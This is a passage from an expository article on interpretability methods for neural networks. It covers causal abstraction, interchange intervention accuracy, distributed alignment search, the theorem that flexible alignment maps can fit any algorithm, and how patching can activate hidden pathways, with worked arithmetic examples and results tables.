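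Later work also checks graphs against the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to FLUX.1, a model that generates images, and stresses that removing a feature from the substitute can't validate the graph, because the graph was derived from the substitute and matches it by definition. Removing features from FLUX.1 itself gave agreement with the graph comparable to the earlier result for a language model. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen studied whether models plan rhymes and required a planning feature both to predict the rhyming word in advance and to affect it causally. The first requirement is informational and the second is interventional.

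Several groups have reproduced the method and many of its findings, according to a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The review describes the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many such graphs to learn how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, the substitute failed to reproduce so much of the computation that researchers can't follow the chain back to the prompt.

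## How does causal abstraction test an explanation by intervention?

Causal abstraction starts from a guess about the network's general algorithm, rather than working backward from one output as an attribution graph does. A researcher writes down a simple procedure that would produce the network's behavior, says where in the network each step takes place, and then intervenes to see whether the network responds as it would if it followed that procedure.

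### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Suppose the network always gives the right sum. It might add i and j first and then add k, or add all three in one step. We can't tell which from its answers, because both procedures give the same sum.

The hypothesis that the network adds i and j first is a small causal model in which the variable S equals i + j, the variable W copies k, and the output is S + W. The researcher picks a location in the network that might play the role of S and tests it with an interchange intervention. This needs two inputs, here the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

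1. Work out the prediction. S is 9 for the source, so giving S that value while running the high-level model on the base changes its output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
2. Copy the activation at the chosen location from the network's run on the source into its run on the base.
3. Check whether the output is 12.

This is activation patching combined with a prediction of the output. The researcher doesn't need to know how the network represents the number 9, because the activation comes from the source run.

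One successful swap is only weak evidence for the explanation. The table shows the output after the swap, depending on what the location supplies to the rest of the network. The source is (4, 5, 6) in both columns.

| What the location supplies | Base (1, 2, 3) | Base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 |
| i + j | 12 | 14 |
| i + k | 12 | 13 |
| j + k | 12 | 12 |
| i + j + k | 15 | 15 |

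With the first base, a location that supplied i + k or j + k would also give 12, because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. With the second base, which the Stanford AI Lab uses in its version of the example, only i + j gives 14. If i, j and k are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the hypothesis has to hold for every pair.

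### The definition

The general definition involves a network, a high-level causal model, and an alignment map τ, which takes a state of the network and returns the values of the high-level variables. Each intervention I on the network also needs a counterpart ω(I) on the high-level model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state a requirement that we can write as

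τ(N_I) = A_ω(I),

where N_I is the state of the network after the intervention and A_ω(I) is the state of the high-level model after the counterpart. In words, intervening on the network and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting the intervention and then carrying it out on the high-level model. If this holds for every intervention that has a counterpart, and these cover every intervention on the high-level model that the researcher wants to consider, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

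In the simplest version, each high-level variable has its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none. The network can have many more connections than the high-level model. For example, the units for S may receive input from k and even correlate with it. If the abstraction holds, any information they carry about k doesn't affect the output.

The copied-bit classifier shows what the definition adds to a measure of information. Let the high-level model have one variable S, which copies X1, and an output that copies S. H1 can implement S, but H2 can't, because swapping H2 never changes the output.

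### A unit that holds the sum and does nothing

Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper has a similar case for addition. The network has three hidden units:

U1 = i + j, U2 = i + j + k, U3 = k.

The weights from these units to the output are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals U2. A probe on U1 would recover i + j perfectly. But replacing U1's value in the run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from the run on (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6, while the hypothesis predicts 12. Swapping any group of units gives 15 if the group includes U2 and 6 otherwise, never 12, so no group plays the role of S.

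Attribution scores would also expose U1, since its score would be zero. Scores are less useful when two units contribute equally. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network adds four numbers, here (3, 4, 5, 2). One hidden unit holds 3 + 4, another holds 5 + 2, and the output is their sum. A standard attribution method gives each unit a score of 7. Interchange interventions distinguish them. If the source input is (0, 0, 5, 2), swapping in the first unit's source value changes the output from 14 to 7, while swapping in the second unit's changes nothing.

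### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match a simple high-level model on every pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. The Stanford AI Lab recommends IIA as a stricter test than ordinary accuracy, because a network can answer every question correctly and still respond to interventions in ways the high-level model doesn't predict.

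An IIA score means little without a baseline. In the copied-bit classifier, the two inputs in a randomly chosen pair have the same value of X1 half the time. For those pairs, swapping S should not change the output. Swapping H2 never changes the output, so H2 scores 50% despite having no effect. If we count only the pairs for which the swap should change the output, H2 scores 0% and H1 still scores 100%.

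Geiger and colleagues required such changes when they tested BERT on a difficult logic task. The model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, with sentences like "every baker eats no bread". BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. An algorithm had labeled the examples by working up from phrases to sentences, for instance by first comparing "odd idea" in one sentence with "idea" in the other. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT succeeded because it had learned similar steps.

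For each step, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried the swap on all million ordered pairs, at many locations. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair passed in both directions. For nearly every step, BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial set of examples, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. The best location for comparing the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. Probes could recover the result of that comparison at almost every location tested, but swaps worked at only a few.

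This is good evidence that BERT carries out some of these steps on some inputs. But the researchers selected the examples by whether the swaps worked, so we can't predict from the result which new sentences the explanation covers.

If researchers can retrain the network, they can also use swaps as training examples, a method called interchange intervention training. With the adding network, for example, they could put the activation from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 3, 5) and adjust the weights until the output was 14. A high IIA afterwards confirms that the training worked, but it isn't evidence of how the network added before.

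### Distributed alignment search

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so testing units one at a time can miss it. Suppose a network holds S and k in two units,

P = S + 2k and Q = 2S − k,

and computes its output as 0.6P + 0.2Q, which equals S + k. For the base (1, 2, 3), P is 9 and Q is 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), they are 21 and 12. Swapping P alone gives 13.2, swapping Q alone gives 7.8, and swapping both gives 15. None of these is 12. However, P + 2Q equals 5S, so S has a direction of its own in the plane of P and Q, at right angles to the direction for k. If we change the activation along that direction only, P and Q both become 15 and the output is 12.

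Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each high-level variable will get.
2. Convert the layer's activations into new coordinates with an invertible function φ.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to a variable with their values from the source run.
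4. Convert back with the inverse of φ and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust φ to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that the training didn't use. In the original version of the method, φ could only rotate the activations.

One of its early successes was on a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Some researchers had argued that solving it takes a symbolic system that neural networks lack. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers could not find this algorithm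 in groups of individual units of a network trained on the task, but they did find it after rotating the activations.

### How a flexible map can do the work

The three-unit adder failed when we swapped groups of units, but it passes if we describe its hidden layer differently. Let S be U2 − U3 and W be U3; U1 is unused. For the source (4, 5, 6), S is 15 − 6 = 9. We put that value into the run on (1, 2, 3), where W is 3. When we convert back, U2 and the output both become 9 + 3 = 12, as the explanation predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, whether we swap S or W, so IIA is 100%.

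Yet the network still adds all three numbers in one step, and U3 still has no effect on the output. The alignment map read k from an idle unit, added it to the new value of S, and wrote the total into U2. The map therefore performed the second addition, which the hypothesis attributes to the network. No rotation of this layer can do this exactly, but a slightly more general linear map can.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit like this for the task with two pairs of objects. One variable records whether the first pair matches but has no effect. Another computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. With a suitable map, the circuit still matches the algorithm that compares each pair first.

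Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists for nearly every network. Take any algorithm for a task, however odd its intermediate steps. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, as far as interchange interventions can test, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another. This is true of texts and of digital images.
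2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption could fail in some language models, though other researchers have found that models can in practice produce nearly all their possible outputs.

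The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For the adding network, it goes roughly like this:

1. Since no two inputs share activations, the map can give each input its own label and write that label into every new coordinate. The coordinate for S then determines S, because anyone who knows the input can work out i + j.
2. A swap creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The coordinate for S now has the label of (4, 5, 6), and the others have the label of (1, 2, 3).
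3. The map has not yet assigned an activation to this combination, so we are free to choose one. The high-level model predicts 12, so we choose an activation that makes the network output 12.
4. We never run out of activations. Small changes to an activation that clearly favors 12 still give 12, so there are uncountably many to choose from, and the swaps use up only a countable number.

None of this depends on how the network adds. If the hypothetical variable held only i, we would choose an activation that gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 instead. We use only the network's ordinary answers and its ability to produce every output, and everything else comes from the map.

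The result suggests that intervening is not enough to make an explanation causal. Every swap in the proof is a real intervention that affects the output, but the swaps don't establish that the hypothetical variable belongs to the network.

### Perfect scores on random networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. On the task with two pairs, rotations gave high IIA in the early layers of a trained network and much lower IIA in the third, which seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. With the more flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. It still exceeded 80% when the network being explained had random weights.

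They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. With flexible maps, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models can't do the task and so violate the theorem's fifth assumption. Presumably a random network scrambles the information in the sentence without erasing it, and a map trained on a million swaps can itself learn the task.

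The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the model stores the order of the names along a direction that a rotation can find, but they say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

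They couldn't always train the perfect map that the theorem guarantees. For the task with two pairs, they also tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, and IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When they trained a flexible map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted those examples with over 99% accuracy. With 1.28 million examples, it couldn't get above 55% even on the training data. So a low score may only mean that the map was too weak, and a high score may mean that it was too strong.

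### Many explanations for one network

Flexible maps aren't the only problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and count how many passed. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed the exclusive-or of two bits. One algorithm for this checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. These algorithms have different intermediate variables, so we might expect at most one of them to describe the network.

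Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by trying to assign each one's variables to groups of units and ranges of activation, without using a trained map. They found 159 assignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. This count excludes assignments that only narrowed another's ranges. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could compute exclusive-or on their own and then interpreting the units in those parts as logic gates. They found 85 subnetworks that computed it perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

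As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first approach and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced their output.

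These counts probably overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with redundant copies may really compute something twice. Two bits also have only four combinations, so a wrong hypothesis has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell as they trained one network to compute more logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. Nobody can count the explanations of a language model. Still, as the researchers say, the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who thinks the problem goes away at scale.

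Having several explanations arguably doesn't matter. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. If two explanations of a network both predict what an intervention will do, an engineer can use either one. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs a further criterion. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different algorithm because it used one more unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to justify leaving out the parts of the network it ignores.

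### Which maps should count?

The most common answer to the triviality theorem is to allow only linear maps. This is convenient and also has some justification, because later layers begin by taking weighted sums of their input activations and can therefore easily use a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly.

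But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols nonlinearly, in a form researchers compare to the layers of an onion. A rule that allows only linear maps would miss variables like these, while a map with no restrictions can find anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. Research on probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and never fully resolved it. The three-unit adder shows that requiring linearity isn't a complete safeguard, since the map that made the false hypothesis pass the test was linear.

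Given the experiments on random models, anyone who reports a high IIA can check it by training the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high there, the original score can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

Another answer is based on representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for when part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the part can sometimes be wrong. U1 in the adder carries the information, but the system doesn't use it to perform the task.

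The third condition means that we sometimes have to prefer a simpler explanation with a lower IIA to be able to say that a network made a mistake. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as matching. An algorithm with that exception written into it would fit the network perfectly. The plain algorithm, without the exception, would fit slightly worse, but only the plain algorithm lets us say that the network misjudged the pair and therefore gave the wrong answer.

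Some philosophers would go further and rule out any map unless there are independent grounds for thinking its variables represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard, however, accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is bizarre, because a researcher can still use the map to control the output, though they deny that every such implementation explains much. This is a reasonable use of "implement", but it makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm much weaker. With the strange map for the three-unit adder, "setting S to 9" means working out the new total and writing it into U2. This controls the output, but we learn nothing from it about how the network adds.

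### Testing on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard judge an explanation mostly by whether it predicts behavior on inputs that nobody used to find it. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs match when one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the ability should extend to arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell those apart. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

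Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In their main experiments, the test sentences were new but the names in them weren't, and the results didn't distinguish the trained model from a randomly initialized one. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the flexible map failed on the randomly initialized model but still scored 100% on the trained one. Rotations also did reasonably well on the trained model.

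Geiger, Harding and Icard also point to work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Locating a variable helped them predict whether a model would handle variations on a task correctly. For example, a model that can judge whether a price falls between two numbers should be able to do so in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

The theorem still holds for new inputs. Its map covers every possible input, including every possible name, so a contrived map that passes the test must exist for a network that solves the task. The test works because training is very unlikely to find that map from a limited set of examples. The test's reliability therefore depends on how different the new inputs are and how flexible the map is, and researchers have to judge both case by case.

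## Does a successful intervention show how the model works on ordinary inputs?

In the copied-bit classifier, H1 and H2 are equal on every input, so we had to change one unit and leave the other alone to find out that only H1 affects the output. That puts the hidden layer in a state that no input produces, such as H1 = 0 with H2 = 1. The test gave the right answer because the output copies H1 whatever H2 is. But a network could have a separate rule for states in which the units disagree, as Ay and Polani's variant does. An experimenter would then be studying a rule that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

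Interventions on part of a larger network carry the same risk. They change the output, but may do so through a pathway that the network doesn't use otherwise.

### How two ordinary activations make an unusual one

A network's natural distribution consists of the activations it produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching can leave this distribution even when every value it copies comes from a natural activation. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the center, the activations (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 × r, or about 1.41 radii, from the center and therefore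 well outside the disc.

Patching can produce activations outside the region that ordinary inputs occupy, for almost any shape of region. If patching never leaves a region, the region must contain every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it, because we can build any combination by starting with an activation that has the first value we want, patching in the second value from an activation that has it, and so on. Among convex regions (those without dents or gaps), only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every combination. Distributed alignment search rotates the axes before patching, so a convex region must still be a box, but with sides parallel to the rotated axes.

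Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models. The methods were adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other. The divergence may not matter in later layers, so this doesn't prove that any published result is wrong.

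### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, then adding any vector v for which Wv = 0 doesn't change that layer's output. Similarly, if later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, replacing a 3 with a 1 in that coordinate doesn't change the model's output, even if no input produces the resulting combination of values.

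Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output when an intervention activates it. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network adds the values of three units and answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" otherwise. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. The researcher takes the average difference between A and B activations in the layer below and adds it to each B activation.

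| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change from B to A, so someone who looked only at the answers would count two successes. For the first kind of B, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. For the second kind, it comes from unit 1, which is also active for some real A inputs.

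A hidden pathway can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. No ordinary activation produces C while the signal is below 1, but the first kind of altered B activation produces it with a signal of 0.8. A researcher who tested the intervention only with weaker signals would miss this side effect.

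An engineer can use unit 3 to turn B answers into A answers, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how the network tells A from B.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had argued about a similar case two years earlier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network whose three hidden units a, b and c hold x, 0 and x, and whose output is 2b + c. The output therefore equals x, and the signal passes through c. Unit a is disconnected, like H2, because it carries the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit b is dormant, which means it would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

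We can patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along the direction that combines a and b equally. This changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect the same output from patching the variable x, even though this patch leaves c unchanged. The patch works because a differs between the two runs and b can change the output, but neither unit does both.

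Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. As in the last section's sentence about Juana and Kristi, the model has to name the person mentioned only once. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, once among the neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A result above 100% means that the patched model favors the wrong name on average.

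| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, minus the part its readers ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The direction among the neurons loses most of its effect when the part of it that provably can't influence anything by itself is removed, and copying the activations of all the neurons at once slightly strengthens the right answer.

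Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Layer 8 has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so activity along at least 2,304 dimensions doesn't affect its output. Some of those dimensions will correlate with any given information in the residual stream, and some other direction will be able to change that information. They found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

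In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, accept the arithmetic but reject the word "illusion". They apply the test from the table's second row to unit c, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network. Part of c's direction has no effect on the output, because changes in b and c can cancel. Without that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject c.

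This objection depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues patch along what remains of c's direction at its reduced length. If we stretch the remainder back to length one, as the original experiments did, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the illusory direction, so in this network either both directions pass the test or both fail. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer swaps them. They consider it more meaningful in a transformer, whose neurons and attention heads do different jobs.

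Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The patch to the neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing nearly half of the preference is a lot for one component, because three such components could reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so its success is little evidence of how the model stores facts.

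The −8% figure seems the most informative one in the exchange. The layer may contain two signals about the names that normally cancel, with the learned direction isolating one of them, but that explanation would also have to account for why random weights work.

### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns the comparison with the whole activation into a general test. Suppose switching the input changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output responds only to the second coordinate. Copying the whole activation leaves the output unchanged. Patching only along the diagonal (1, 1) moves the activation by (½, ½), which changes the output by ½. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction,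 as the other diagonal does here.

They compared learned directions with whole activations at 18,221 locations in six small language models, where a location is one part of the sentence at one layer. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had an effect but the whole activation had no significant positive effect, the pattern Makelov and colleagues described. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the entire input.

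Much of the excess comes from training the directions with the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has the same effect as switching the input. With the usual objective, the median effect was 1.64 to 3 times that of switching the input, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to train the directions to match the effect of switching the input, the median direction came within 3% of it. Many directions have an effect of the right size, though, so this correction doesn't guarantee that training finds the one the model uses.

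### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason. For *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore built hidden pathways into four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

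Each planted unit computes max(0, u·x − b), where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value that u·x reached on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers are unchanged. If an intervention pushes x beyond its usual range in that direction, the unit becomes active and can shift the answer. Each altered model had 24 of these units, and they came in four types:

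- Silent pathways are new units that write directly toward an answer.
- Hijacking pathways feed into one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways feed into 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways feed into 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its usual range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. These included copying whole activations, adding average differences at up to five times their natural size, and several versions of distributed alignment search. After each intervention, they switched off the planted pathways and checked the answer again. If a successful intervention stopped working, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

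They then asked whether a researcher could have identified these cases without knowing about the pathways. The obvious clue is how far the altered activation lies from natural ones, which they measured both as the distance to the nearest natural activation and as the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest. They scored each measure by how often it was larger for a wrong-mechanism success than for a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.

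Both distances did worse than guessing on the gender task, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task. Interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism often produced activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, typical-looking change to the activation, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. A procedure from Grant and colleagues, which adds the unusual part of an activation to ordinary runs and measures the effect, scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

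A test further downstream did better:

1. Record the range of each later neuron across ordinary runs that give the same answer as the altered run.
2. Repeat the intervention, but hold every later neuron within its recorded range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

If most of it disappears, the answer depended on activity that doesn't occur when the model ordinarily gives that answer. The table compares this range test with the two distances. The first three types of pathway are "visible" because they push single units out of range.

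| Model and task | Distances, visible pathways | Range test, visible pathways | Range test, in-range pathways | Range test with projection, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
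| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways are partly due to how Liu and Chen decided what counted as a wrong mechanism. They did so by switching the pathway off, and holding a silent unit in its usual range, which is zero, comes close to doing the same. In-range pathways are the fairer test, and holding single neurons within range mostly fails on them. The last column shows a variant that first moves each layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to similar natural activations. This helps with unusual combinations, but not for the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-2.

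Distributed alignment search was especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the preference in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. On the "is" or "are" task, the same was true of at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred the search from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, it still succeeded in 12% to 26% of attempts on the gender task in GPT-2, and every success came mainly through the planted pathways. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if training could have found a shortcut.

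### Models without planted pathways

Experiments with planted pathways can't show how often hidden pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen applied the range test to the unmodified models. They counted a success as suspect if the preference supplied by unusual activity exceeded a typical run's entire preference for its answer. For standard interventions in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect. In Pythia-6.9B, they also prevented distributed alignment search from using the direction it had originally found and the direction along which activations vary most. None of its 2,232 successes was suspect, so the genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

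The restricted search produced more suspect successes in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other models, though standard interventions did not. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of its 154 successes were suspect with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30%. All of them came from patching the last word's activation at layer 20, and in each the intervention drove ordinarily active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because no one can switch off an unknown pathway to check. Holding neurons within range can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which distorts the measurement.

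The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for visible pathways but at most 2.6% for in-range ones. The range test also covers only neurons at the last word, not attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention at its original values, the total excess of learned directions over whole activations fell by 58%. Their 4,300 locations, about a quarter of the total, therefore don't contradict the 0.8%. They also counted any significant effect, however small, whereas Liu and Chen counted only changed answers that depended heavily on unusual neuron activity.

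### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to keep the altered activation close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues do this in distributed alignment search by penalizing the distance between each patched activation and the average natural activation with the same values of the high-level variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, directions trained with the penalty alone also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Distance measures performed poorly in Liu and Chen's experiments, which supports this warning.

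Other researchers try to keep steered activations close to natural ones. Natural activations often lie along a curve, so pushing one in a straight line moves it off the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), straight-line steering pushed a model's predicted distribution of numbers far from the intended one, while steering along the curve kept it much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the surface where natural activations lie gives outputs more like those of an unsteered model. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a second model on a language model's activations. That second model can move a steered activation back toward the natural ones. These methods make steering more predictable, but researchers using them still assess the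 activation at the point where they change it, and an activation that looks ordinary there can have unusual effects later in the computation.

Liu and Chen instead penalized unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2 with visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes on the gender task that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. They haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

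Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation at the same location takes less compute and needs no training. But copying one word's activation still mixes activations from two runs. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments on Pythia-410m, copying the whole activations of two words had about 120% of the effect of switching the entire input. Copying a complete layer at every word avoids the mixture, because another input produces that state. But it has exactly the same effect as switching the input, so it can't show which part of the layer matters.

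## What must a causal account establish beyond correlation?

A patch can change a model's answer through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary inputs. So an explanation based on a real intervention can still be wrong about how the model works. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several further standards for causal accounts, and we can test them on small networks whose workings we already know.

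### Stating what an experiment estimates

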